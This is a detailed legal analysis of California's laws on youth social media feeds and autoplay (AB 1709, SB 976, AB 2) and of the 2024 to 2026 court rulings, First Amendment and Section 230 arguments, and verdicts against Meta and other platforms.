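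The bookstore is a fair comparison if the bookseller remembers what a customer bought last time, but the television network is a poor one because it sends every viewer the same schedule. Streaming services are the closest match and may reveal an inconsistency in the law. SB 976 defines an addictive feed as a selection of media that users generate or share, and AB 1709 seems to use the same definition. If so, Netflix could recommend a studio film to a 15-year-old based on her viewing history, while TikTok could not recommend another user's video. TikTok could argue that this singles out certain speakers, which sometimes leads to strict scrutiny. But the Senate staff noted that the Ninth Circuit had already refused to treat a law as content-based just because it focuses on social media.

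The three companies recently lost a similar argument over SB 976. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block that law for any of them (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The companies can now add that AB 1709 is harsher because it has no exception for parental consent, but the lack of an exception does not affect whether a feed is speech.

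Minors' own speech rights, which the Senate staff accepted, also bear on the case. Meta raised teenagers' interests in a statement to the Associated Press, saying the law would force it either to drop features that make its apps suitable for teenagers or to separate "thousands of California teens" from their friends and relatives. "Thousands" is probably far too low if Meta did close the accounts. California has roughly half a million children in each year of age, or about 1.5 million aged 13 to 15. The Senate analysis cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 63% of American teenagers used Instagram. At that rate, about 945,000 Californians aged 13 to 15 would use it, and even if younger teenagers use it much less, the total would be in the hundreds of thousands.

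However, Meta's legal claims do not match this statement well. The part of AB 1709 that could cut teenagers off is the duty to delete their accounts, and Meta challenges that duty only under Section 230. A First Amendment challenge to it would have been easy to answer, because Meta can keep all those accounts by turning off two features.

### Autoplay

Meta claims that the autoplay ban violates the First Amendment, and it makes this claim separately from the one about feeds. According to The Dispute Index's summary of Google's complaint, Google appears to use the First Amendment only against the feed restriction and to challenge the autoplay restriction under Section 230.

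Google's practice may explain the difference. YouTube has turned autoplay off by default for users under 18 since 2021, so its lawyers would have trouble arguing that YouTube needs autoplay to express itself to a 14-year-old. Meta has the harder task of explaining what autoplay communicates. A recommendation implies that a video is worth watching, but starting the video automatically adds very little to that message, whatever the video is about. Meta's best answer is probably that speakers may decide how to present their material as well as what to include, as a radio station does when it plays one song after another. That argument will probably persuade fewer judges than the claim about feeds.

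## How courts have ruled on similar laws

Federal judges have been ruling on state laws like AB 1709 since 2023, and their rulings are a better guide to the strength of the companies' First Amendment claims than the complaints are. SB 976 is the closest match because it defines the feeds it restricts in almost the same words. Most of the rulings were on requests for preliminary injunctions, so the judges were predicting the outcome from incomplete records.

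### What the Supreme Court has decided

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that minors have substantial speech rights, and that a state cannot create a new category of speech to keep from children just because it considers the speech harmful. He applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted games based on their violent content. California's evidence did not meet that standard. The majority wanted proof that violent games caused harm, but the state's studies had found only correlations with small, brief effects, such as players making louder noises afterward.

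*Brown* would be a strong precedent for the companies if a court applied strict scrutiny to AB 1709, because several of the statute's findings rest on the same kind of correlation. But a court may not apply strict scrutiny. The law in *Brown* restricted which games children could get, whereas AB 1709 lets a 15-year-old watch any video she finds by searching or subscribing and restricts only how the next video reaches her.

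*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) matters more because it is about feeds. Florida and Texas had restricted large platforms from removing or demoting users' posts, and NetChoice brought facial challenges, which contest a law as a whole. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had focused on the main feeds of services like Facebook without examining what else the laws covered, such as private messages or payment services. The need to examine everything a law covers makes facial challenges much harder to win.

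Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices on this point, also said that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they apply their own content standards to their main feeds. She described those feeds as personalized, which helps the companies. But she added in a footnote that the opinion did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior and ignore independent content standards. Both sides can cite her opinion because real feeds respond to users' behavior and also apply content standards.

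In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a six-justice majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, so the state may block their access to it, and that the burden on adults is a side effect.

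California can cite *Free Speech Coalition* in defense of age checks, but the case is not a close match, because it concerned pornography and a 15-year-old has a right to see most of what is on YouTube. The state has a better argument that AB 1709 may place little burden on adults. An adult who refuses an age check could still use an account without a personalized feed, if the platform offers one, whereas an adult who refuses one on a pornographic site in Texas cannot see any of its content.

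### SB 976 from the first suit to the companies' own

NetChoice sued over SB 976 on 12 November 2024, less than two months after Newsom signed it. In its complaint, NetChoice (2024) argued that platforms combine many people's posts into a distinctive expressive product, and that the state may not require teenagers to get a parent's permission to see it. It challenged every provision on its face and added as-applied claims for five of its members.

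On 31 December, Judge Davila blocked California from enforcing the law's limits on notifications at certain hours and its disclosure requirement. He did not block the feed rules, because NetChoice had not shown that most or all of the feeds they cover are expressive. He wrote that when a feed recommends posts based solely on a user's past activity, "there is no apparent message being conveyed". If a user infers that the platform thinks she likes football, he regarded that as her own interpretation.

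Davila still wanted an appeals court to review his conclusions before the law changed anything. He wrote in an order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California that SB 976 could "fundamentally reorient" the companies' relationship with their users, and on 2 January 2025 he paused the whole law for 30 days. The Ninth Circuit then kept the pause in place during the appeal in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025).

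A three-judge panel decided that appeal on 9 September 2025, mostly in California's favor. Writing for the panel in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) rejected the facial challenge to the feed rules because NetChoice had not shown that their unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. The panel declined to decide which algorithmic feeds count as speech, since *Moody* had left that question open.

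The panel required each company to bring its own as-applied claim, describing feeds that range from those carrying "a platform's unique message to the world" to those reflecting "users' revealed preferences to them".

NetChoice won its challenge to the provision on like counts. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, the panel found the provision content-based and applied strict scrutiny. The provision failed because California could have encouraged websites to offer voluntary filters instead. By contrast, JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025) reported that the rule setting minors' accounts to private by default satisfied intermediate scrutiny. The two results suggest that the Ninth Circuit may treat other design features differently depending on whether they convey facts. Autoplay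 doesn't convey a fact the way a like count does by showing how many people approved of a photograph, and it is facts that the state may not easily suppress.

The rest of the challenge came too early or depended too heavily on facts, according to *9th Circ. Declines To Block Most Of Social Media Addiction Law* (Berg, 2025). The table shows the legal position after Davila's August 2026 order.

| Provision of SB 976 | Ruling | Can California enforce it? |
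| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalized feeds for minors only with parental consent | Facial challenge failed in 2025; Davila refused the companies' own motions in 2026 | Yes |
| One-hour default daily limit on those feeds | Davila refused the companies' motions in 2026 | Yes |
| Private accounts by default | Ninth Circuit upheld it under intermediate scrutiny | Yes |
| Limits on showing like and share counts | Ninth Circuit found that it fails strict scrutiny | No |
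| Limits on notifications at certain hours | Davila blocked it in 2024 | No |
| Disclosure requirement | Davila blocked it in 2024 | No |

NetChoice asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case with a larger panel, and the court refused on 6 November 2025. A week later, Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits, which no longer challenged the whole law. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) targets the consent rule, the one-hour default and the setting that lets a parent choose an unpersonalized feed. New York and other states filed a brief supporting California.

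### Why Judge Davila found the feeds not expressive

Davila signed his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 5 August 2026. A company that alleges a speech violation must first show that the law affects its speech. Only then must the state justify the law. Davila decided that all three companies had probably failed at the first step, so he did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny or weigh California's evidence that feeds harm children. If the Ninth Circuit decides that the law does affect the companies' speech, a court will still have to do both.

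Each company had told Davila what message its feed expresses. TikTok said it was assuring viewers that a video fits its values and that they will find it informative or entertaining. YouTube's message was similar, and Meta said it wants users to see their own interests reflected. Davila summarized these messages as "we think you will find this content interesting" and answered that the companies hold no such opinion about any particular post. Their software uses a person's history and characteristics to predict what will keep her engaged. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

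The companies replied that employees design these systems, set their goals and monitor them. Davila did not dispute the facts, but he thought human involvement could not turn something unexpressive into expression. He adopted the state's lawyer's comparison of a feed to a sentence with a blank in it: we are showing you *blank* because we think it will interest you. In his view, the companies write the sentence, but an algorithm fills in the blank, and the First Amendment protects the editorial judgment of choosing what goes there.

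**Moderation and personalization.** Davila then had to decide whether this prediction could be separated from content moderation, which *Moody* protects. The companies said it could not, but he found two stages in all three systems. The platform first applies its written rules, which may keep a nude image or a post promoting voter suppression from being considered for recommendation. Statistical models then rank what remains. Meta's expert described models that estimate how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish the video. Meta combines these estimates into a single score.

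An invented example shows where the companies' argument is strongest. Suppose Instagram gives a finished view 1 point and a comment 5. Clip A has an 80% chance of a finished view and a 2% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Clip B has a 50% chance of a finished view and a 6% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and ranks lower. If Meta raises a comment to 10 points, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.1. B then ranks first, and users may see more posts that provoke arguments.

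People at Meta choose those weights, and they could fairly say that in doing so they decide what kind of place Instagram should be. On Davila's reasoning, the choice is still about users' behavior, because the weights are the same whether a clip is about baking or immigration. The Ninth Circuit could reasonably take either view, and the companies probably most need to add detailed evidence about such choices.

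*Moody* drew on older cases in which a state had forced speakers to carry messages they did not want. Florida could not make the *Miami Herald* print a candidate's reply to its criticism, and Massachusetts could not make parade organizers admit a group whose message they rejected. Davila saw no such compulsion in SB 976, which lets platforms exclude whatever they dislike and does not require them to include anything. The law only stops them from using personal information to choose what a minor sees.

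*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is a better precedent for the companies. The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs to them. The companies argued that if a drug sales representative may use data about a doctor to improve a pitch, a platform may use data about a viewer to choose a video. Davila replied that the representative already had a message for the data to improve, while a personalized feed has no message of its own.

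Davila also wrote that moderation has a "moral valence" that personalization lacks. When Meta removes hate speech, it tells users that hate speech is bad, but it can recommend cat videos without having a view on cats.

This looks like one of the weaker parts of the order. An editor who collects the year's most popular poems makes no moral judgment, but banning the book would clearly raise a First Amendment problem. Davila himself quoted the Supreme Court's statement in the parade case, *Hurley* (1995), that protection does not require "a narrow, succinctly articulable message". His description of the feeds as "dumb pipes" comes from Justice Samuel Alito's opinion in *Moody*, which only two other justices joined.

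As a fallback, the companies argued that SB 976 violates users' right to receive information. Davila answered that minors can still search for anything on the platforms. YouTube and TikTok objected that searching is a poor substitute when a service holds billions of videos. He rejected this objection, partly because he had already decided that the feeds themselves are not expressive.

That reason does not fully meet the objection. A teenager has a right to watch a chemistry lesson because the lesson is speech, however it reached her. A better answer is that the law still lets her find the video by searching. But that answer concerns how much the law burdens her right, and judges normally weigh burdens when they apply one of the scrutiny tests.

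Davila also rejected Meta's claim that the law restricts its right to distribute other people's speech, and YouTube's claim that "verified parent" is too vague to obey. He noted that further evidence could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional. EPIC (2026), whose brief he cited more than once, concluded that the companies lose once they must make specific factual claims about their feeds. One judge's early ruling is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it does show that suing individually has not solved the companies' problem.

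### The newspaper analogy and the appeal

The companies appealed on 11 August and asked Davila to block the feed rules during the appeal. TikTok warned that his reasoning would let the government "prohibit the New York Times from recommending news stories to viewers" based on their interests (MediaPost, *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions*). Google called the ruling unprecedented. Meta said the limits would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" (MediaPost, *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations*, 2026).

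TikTok's analogy raises a real difficulty for Davila's main reasoning, which does not depend on who made the posts. If predicting a reader's tastes is not expressive on TikTok, it is hard to see why it would be on a newspaper's website. The newspaper does differ in that an editor has judged each article worth publishing before any software recommends it. SB 976 also would not reach the newspaper's own articles, because it covers only media that users generate or share.

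California would need another reason why a state could not ban the newspaper's recommendations, and it can point to courts' deep suspicion of laws that single out the press. An appeals court that shares TikTok's worry could also uphold SB 976 on narrower grounds, by limiting its ruling to services that recommend strangers' posts without having judged each post individually.

Davila refused the renewed request on 21 August. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) quotes his finding that the companies had not shown that complying during the appeal would cause them irreparable harm. He had paused the same law in January 2025, but since then the Ninth Circuit had allowed the feed rules to take effect, and the companies had lost on the evidence they submitted.

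On 10 September, the day Newsom signed AB 1709, the platforms asked the Ninth Circuit to stop enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). California replied on 6 October that algorithmic feeds are addictive and harm children in many ways (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). The appeal was still undecided then. If the court publishes an opinion on whether such feeds are speech, it will bind the judges in all three AB 1709 suits.

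Until then, the choice of judge may matter. Meta and Google filed their AB 1709 suits in Davila's district, where judges can transfer related cases to a colleague who already knows the subject. TikTok challenged SB 976 in that district but filed its AB 1709 suit in Los Angeles, where a different judge will hear it unless the case moves. Davila's order does not bind that judge, who may or may not find it persuasive.

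### The Age-Appropriate Design Code

The 2022 design code was under injunction longer than SB 976, largely because parts of it required companies to assess content. NetChoice sued on 14 December 2022, before the code took effect. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) cites a coalition letter about a similar federal bill to warn that officials could pressure services into removing too much speech. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a district court blocked the entire code in September 2023, and the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that injunction in August 2024.

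The duty to write impact assessments stayed blocked. A company would have had to report whether its product might expose children to harmful material and then plan to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit thought this made companies give opinions about speech and act as censors for the state. The judges sent the case back on the other provisions because the lower court had not examined the code's full range of uses, which *Moody* requires.

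NetChoice filed its *First Amended Complaint* (2024) on 31 October 2024 and won a second injunction in 2025. California appealed again, and the judges heard argument in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California's Internet Safety Injunction* (2026) described their task as applying the Supreme Court's latest decision on internet speech.

On 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out most of the second injunction too, but kept the block on some restrictions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court voids most of injunction* (2026). In two conclusions that matter for AB 1709, the court found that NetChoice was unlikely to succeed against the code's definition of who must comply or its requirement to estimate users' ages, according to Grande's *9th Circ. Partially Lifts Block On Calif. Kids' Privacy Law* (2026).

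The code covered services that children are "likely" to use, a test that can depend partly on what a service offers. AB 1709 covers services that have certain features, so the companies have even less reason to call it content-based. The ruling on age estimation is also encouraging for the state, but the court was considering a facial challenge and said a company could still show that a particular method burdens its users too much.

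AB 2246, the 2026 replacement, drops the impact assessments, the part of the code that California had clearly failed to defend. Its new rules on contract terms and children's data look fairly safe from a free-speech challenge because they govern transactions.

The new duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to children is legally riskier. If "harm" includes the effects of what a child reads, companies will have to decide which posts are harmful and limit them, and challengers will again raise the objection that defeated the impact assessments. If it means only harm from design, such as lost sleep, the state has an easier case. Challengers can also argue that the duty is too general for a company to know in advance what the law requires. Because AB 2246 repeals the old code, NetChoice will probably have to amend its suit again or file a new one.

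### Laws in other states

In its 2024 complaint, NetChoice pointed to early injunctions against laws in Mississippi, Ohio and Arkansas. Those laws generally required a parent's consent before a minor could open an account, so they blocked access to everything on a platform. But in August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law during an appeal. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that result but wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. As his opinion shows, an emergency order can let a state enforce a law that courts may later strike down, so it is not a reliable sign of the final ruling.

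**Florida.** HB 3 bars children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms that many children use heavily and that have features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Those aged 14 and 15 need a parent's consent. A federal judge blocked the law in June 2025, but in November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, voted two to one to suspend the injunction. The majority thought the law was content-neutral and likely to pass intermediate scrutiny. The decision does not bind California's courts, but it helps California's case. AB 1709 lets 13-year-olds keep accounts that Florida would bar, so judges who accept Florida's law should find California's easier to accept.

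**Virginia.** A Virginia law limits users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent changes the limit. A federal judge blocked it in early 2026, but Davila left California free to enforce SB 976's similar-looking one-hour default. The important difference is that Virginia's limit applies to the whole service, so a teenager who has used up her hour cannot read a friend's post or look up the news. Under SB 976, she loses only the personalized feed. AB 1709 is closer to SB 976 because it sets no cap on how long anyone may watch.

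The closest ruling on autoplay is *NetChoice v. Reyes* (2024), in which a federal judge blocked a Utah law requiring platforms to turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications on minors' accounts. He applied strict scrutiny because he found the law content-based: it covered services built around social interaction but not others that use the same features. Meta wants a California judge to follow this ruling, but the Ninth Circuit has refused to treat a law as content-based merely because it focuses on social media. AB 1709 is also less open to the objection that it is content-based, because it could cover services with no social function, such as Netflix.

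### How AB 1709 differs from SB 976

AB 1709 uses SB 976's definition of a feed, so a Ninth Circuit ruling that such feeds are not speech would defeat most of the companies' First Amendment case against both laws. If the court rules that they are speech, California will have to justify AB 1709 under one of the scrutiny tests, and the differences between the two laws will matter much more.

| | SB 976 | AB 1709 | Whom the difference helps |
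| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parental consent | A parent can allow a personalized feed | No consent option | Mainly the companies |
| Age line | Under 18 | Under 16 | The state |
| Main features still at issue | Personalized feeds | Personalized feeds, autoplay and any feature the Attorney General adds | The state on autoplay; the companies on later additions |
| Accounts | No deletion duty | A platform that offers under-16s no account without addictive features must delete their accounts | The companies |

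The companies' best new argument is probably the lack of a parental consent option. Under strict scrutiny, a judge would ask why California could not let parents decide, as it does in SB 976. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a rule that applies even when parents would consent is harder to defend as no broader than necessary.

California can reply that the companies attacked the parental consent option when they had it. In its 2025 complaint, Google objected that SB 976 burdens minors' right to discover content without a parent's permission, according to Bloomberg Government. Google now complains that parents have no say. Both objections can be correct, since one law may burden teenagers and the other their parents, but the state's lawyers can point out the change. They can also cite *Brown*, where Scalia doubted that a state may restrict children's speech by giving parents a veto.

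AB 1709 does not restrict 16- and 17-year-olds, who have the strongest claim among minors to be treated like adults. That makes it easier for the state to argue that the law restricts no more speech than it needs to. But the exemption makes only a modest difference in practice, because SB 976 still requires parental consent for these teenagers to get a personalized feed.

The autoplay rule could survive even if courts strike down the feed rule. The Attorney General's power to add features could lead to legal problems later, because the obvious additions are notifications and like counts, and California has already lost in court on both under SB 976. A new notification rule might have a better chance in court if it covered every kind of app, but AB 1709 covers only platforms on which addictive features are a significant part of the service.

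SB 976 has nothing comparable to the duty to delete accounts. One of Davila's answers to the companies was that minors remain free under SB 976 to search for what they want. That answer is weaker when accounts are deleted, because a teenager who has lost an Instagram account may have little left to search and no way to post.

Deleting accounts could also strengthen the companies' claim of irreparable harm. A company that turns off a feed in January can turn it back on in June if it wins, but it cannot easily restore deleted photographs and messages or bring back users who have moved elsewhere. California answers that a platform can keep the accounts by turning the features off. That response should work against Meta and Google, which have the engineers to do it. A small company whose whole product is a personalized feed would have a better case, but none has sued alongside them.

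## Section 230, the social media trials and AB 2

Besides the First Amendment, the companies' main argument against AB 1709 is Section 230, the federal law that limits online services' liability for other people's content. Section 230 matters even more for AB 2, because a family suing under that law will have to blame the platform's design, not what users posted. The Ninth Circuit has not decided whether Section 230 protects allegedly addictive features. Trials over harm to young users went ahead in 2026 without that decision, and Meta agreed to pay state governments up to $17.1 billion.

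### What a family must prove under AB 2

Under California's ordinary negligence law, anyone who injures another person through a lack of reasonable care must pay for the harm. AB 2 raises the damages that a large social media company owes when its negligence injures someone under 18, but it does not add to the company's legal duties. The plaintiff must still prove that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused her injury. If she was partly to blame, the usual rules reduce her award.

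The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2* (2026) covers social media platforms with gross revenues above $100 million a year. It uses an existing definition that requires a substantial function of the service to be letting users interact socially, with profiles, lists of contacts and posts that others can see. AB 2 therefore does not cover Netflix, although AB 1709 may.

A company that loses must pay the larger of two amounts:

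- $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child
- three times the child's actual damages

The $1 million maximum in news reports applies only to the first amount. The second has no cap.

Suppose a platform's parental time limit stops working without warning, and a 14-year-old uses the app through the night on 90 school nights. She needs treatment, and a jury values her losses at $100,000. If the court counts each night as a violation, the first formula gives $450,000 (90 × $5,000) and the second gives $300,000 (3 × $100,000), so she receives the larger amount. If the court counts the broken control as one violation, the first formula gives only $5,000, so she receives $300,000. With losses of $400,000, the second formula would give $1.2 million, more than the supposed maximum.

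AB 2 does not define "violation", so courts will have to decide in the first few cases how to count them. They may also have to decide whether a plaintiff receives ordinary damages on top of those AB 2 provides. The statute makes its remedies "cumulative" to others, and the staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2 (Lowenthal)* (2025), describes a platform as "additionally liable". On that reading, the girl with $400,000 in losses could ask for $1.6 million in total, but a judge might decide that triple damages already include the ordinary award.

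AB 2 is not retroactive and excludes any case pending on or before 1 January 2027, so the thousands of families already suing gain nothing from it. The law expires on 1 January 2035. Los Angeles courts grouped the existing lawsuits together in 2022, and the first verdict came in March 2026. At that pace, a family that sues in 2028 would get a verdict in 2032, so juries may make few AB 2 awards before the law expires.

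Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal said of the companies the law targets, "They will change their design when it hurts them in the wallet," in KALW's *Bill aims to increase penalties for social media abuse of minors* (2026). If 1,000 children each won $1 million from Meta, the $1 billion total would be about 1.2% of the $83.28 billion in income it reported for 2025. The threat is larger than this suggests, because triple damages have no cap and most such cases end in settlements, which all become more expensive when the possible award is higher.

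The November lawsuits challenge AB 1709 but not AB 2. A company that wanted to block AB 2 in advance would struggle to find anyone to sue, because injured children and their families, rather than state officials, enforce it. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court largely rejected an advance challenge to a Texas abortion law that only private people could enforce. Companies will probably raise their objections to AB 2 as defenses when families sue.

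### The dispute over AB 2 in the Legislature

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2 (Lowenthal)* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 30 June, summarizes the arguments for and against the bill. Common Sense Media sponsored it, and its supporters included the California School Boards Association and the Los Angeles County Office of Education. They argued that it would change only the damages and would push companies to take precautions they now refuse to take. One of the statute's findings is that schools bear part of the cost of children's injuries, but AB 2 gives schools no claim of their own.

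The California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, CCIA, TechNet and EFF opposed AB 2. Chamber of Progress argued that most experts see no proof that social media directly causes poor mental health in teenagers. This objection is weaker against AB 2 than against a general ban, because each plaintiff must prove that the company's negligence injured her in particular.

Opponents also argued that AB 2 regulates speech and treats large social media companies differently from other services. Staff replied that the duty of ordinary care is neutral because it applies to everyone, but the higher damages apply only to large social media platforms. The Supreme Court is wary of financial burdens that single out certain speakers. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), it struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell on a handful of big newspapers. California can respond that AB 2 penalizes careless product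 design, not publishing, but a court would have to accept that description.

Staff were also too confident when they wrote that the First Amendment offers no immunity for expressive conduct that falls below ordinary care and causes harm. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a soldier's father could not recover damages from people who had picketed his son's funeral, because the Constitution protected their speech even though it hurt him.

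The opponents' more practical objection is that AB 2 amounts to a requirement to check everyone's age, because it applies even when a company does not know that a user is a child. Staff answered, correctly, that the bill creates no new liability, but the extra damages make it more expensive for a company not to know who is under 18. A company could avoid the checks by making its product safe enough for everyone, though it might find the checks cheaper.

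### When a complaint about design is really about content

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it after a New York judge ruled in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, was legally a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Judges at first read the provision very broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man received death threats after an anonymous user posted fake advertisements with his phone number. He had repeatedly asked AOL to remove them, but a federal appeals court rejected his negligence suit.

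The Ninth Circuit now asks what duty the company allegedly broke. Section 230 bars the claim if the company could meet that duty only by checking, changing or removing other people's posts, because the claim would then treat the company as a publisher. Otherwise, the claim may go ahead.

| Ninth Circuit case | Complaint | Did Section 230 bar the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) | A site recommended groups and sent notifications that put a user in touch with a drug dealer | Yes |
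| *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) | A filter showing users' speed encouraged dangerous driving | No |
| *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024) | An anonymous messaging app was unsafe by design and broke its promise to expose bullies | Yes for the design claim, no for the broken promise |
| *Doe v. Grindr* (2025) | A dating app matched a 15-year-old with adults who assaulted him | Yes |

*Lemmon* is the precedent families rely on most. Three young men were recording their speed with a Snapchat filter when their car reached 113 miles per hour and hit a tree, killing them. Two of the families argued that Snap knew the filter encouraged speeding. The court let them sue because a manufacturer's duty to make a reasonably safe product "differs markedly from the duties of publishers". Snap could have removed the filter without deleting or altering any messages.

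The companies can cite *Dyroff*, where the harmful features were recommendations and notifications, which the court treated as tools for passing along what other users had written. Autoplay falls between *Dyroff* and the Snap case. The platform's software starts the next video automatically, much as Snap supplied its own filter, but someone else made the video.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers handles the federal lawsuits that accuse social media companies of addicting children. In 2023, she assessed the platforms' features one by one and dismissed only some of the plaintiffs' main claims, Courthouse News reported. She found that Section 230 barred claims that the platforms set no default time limits, had endless feeds and used algorithms to promote addictive use. It did not bar claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks or the lack of tools for users to limit their own time.

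Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who handles the parallel cases in Los Angeles Superior Court, read *Lemmon* more broadly. She allowed negligence claims over features that allegedly addict children regardless of what the posts are about.

The difference could matter a great deal for AB 2 because California families who sue Meta, Google, Snap or TikTok's American company can usually stay in state court, where Kuhl's approach has prevailed so far. All four companies have their headquarters in California, and federal courts generally hear negligence claims under state law only when the two sides are from different states. Kuhl's rulings do not bind other judges, and an appeals court could reverse them. But if her view survives, AB 2 will increase damages for many of the features that Gonzalez Rogers put off limits.

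The companies challenged AB 1709 in federal court, and Gonzalez Rogers's rulings are probably their best support under Section 230. Meta can argue that if a family cannot sue over an endless feed chosen by an algorithm, because the suit would treat Instagram as a publisher, then California cannot fine Meta for offering one.

California's best answer may be *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019). The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's ban on processing bookings for unlicensed holiday rentals, because the websites could comply without monitoring owners' listings. Meta could obey AB 1709 by showing posts from followed accounts in date order, without reading any of them. The state's case is even stronger on autoplay, since every video stays available and the viewer only has to press play. Even the duty to delete accounts depends on the holder's age, not on what they posted.

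The companies' two main arguments are also hard to reconcile, because they call the feed their own expression under the First Amendment and other people's information under Section 230. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a video of a choking "challenge" that TikTok recommended to a ten-year-old, Nylah Anderson, who died trying to copy it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect it. The decision does not bind judges in California, and the Senate staff's analysis of AB 2 wrongly attributes it to the Ninth Circuit.

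The companies can reasonably answer that a newspaper expresses itself by choosing which letters to print, even though its readers wrote them. California has a similar problem because it persuaded Judge Davila that personalized feeds express nothing, and now cannot easily adopt the reasoning in *Anderson* that a recommendation is the platform's own speech.

### The rulings in the states' case against Meta

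California and other states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of using harmful design features, misleading the public about safety and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. In 2024, Judge Gonzalez Rogers relied on Section 230 to dismiss parts of the claim that Meta's designs were an unfair business practice, according to the state attorneys general's *States Answer Brief* (2025). It was harder for Meta to use Section 230 against the claims about misleading statements, because Meta made those statements itself. In July 2026, she ruled that four states could present evidence that Meta had lied about its content moderation, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026).

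On 29 June 2026, she denied Meta summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. A judge grants summary judgment only if the important facts are not in real dispute and they entitle one side to win. Her ruling meant that a jury could reasonably find for the states, but it left open whether Meta had broken the law.

She also found it undisputed that Meta had not followed the notice and parental consent requirements of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote that this was "consistent with its position" that it did not have to follow them. The finding did not by itself establish a violation, because the requirements apply to services that are directed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting data from them.

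Meta and TikTok had appealed her earlier Section 230 rulings. On 10 August, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2026) dismissed the appeals for a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit. Companies can normally appeal only after a final judgment. As EPIC explains, a narrow exception allows immediate appeals of certain decisions. It covers some forms of immunity from being sued, because a defendant loses that protection by going through a trial. The panel held that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability", as quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). A company can raise such a defense at trial and appeal afterward if it loses.

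The panel therefore decided when the companies could appeal, not whether Gonzalez Rogers had applied Section 230 correctly. Its ruling neither weakens nor strengthens the companies' Section 230 claims against AB 1709. The ruling let about 2,400 lawsuits proceed, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026), and the court also refused to pause the states' trial.

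Meta settled that case before a verdict, so the Ninth Circuit is unlikely to review its rulings. The AB 1709 suits may produce an answer sooner than the remaining injury cases, because either side can immediately appeal a preliminary injunction decision.

### The verdicts of 2026

New Mexico won the first large verdict, in a case where its attorney general accused Meta of misleading consumers about the safety of its products. In March, a jury imposed the maximum civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. AB 2 uses the same $5,000 figure, but its cap per child would prevent such a total in a single child's case.

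On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed Instagram and YouTube, and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. On 9 June, Judge Kuhl denied Meta and Google a new trial and again rejected their Section 230 argument (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). If AB 2 had applied, it would have tripled the part of the award that compensated her for her injury.

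School districts are suing too, mainly over the cost of counseling and other help for students. The first of these cases to approach trial came from Breathitt County, Kentucky, which has about 1,600 students. Meta settled it in May. DeKalb County, Georgia, which has more than 90,000 students, wants up to $4.3 billion for future mental health costs, according to The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

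The states' case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended Meta's record on child safety when he began testifying a week later, Education Week (2026) reported. The settlement came the next day, before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to appear.

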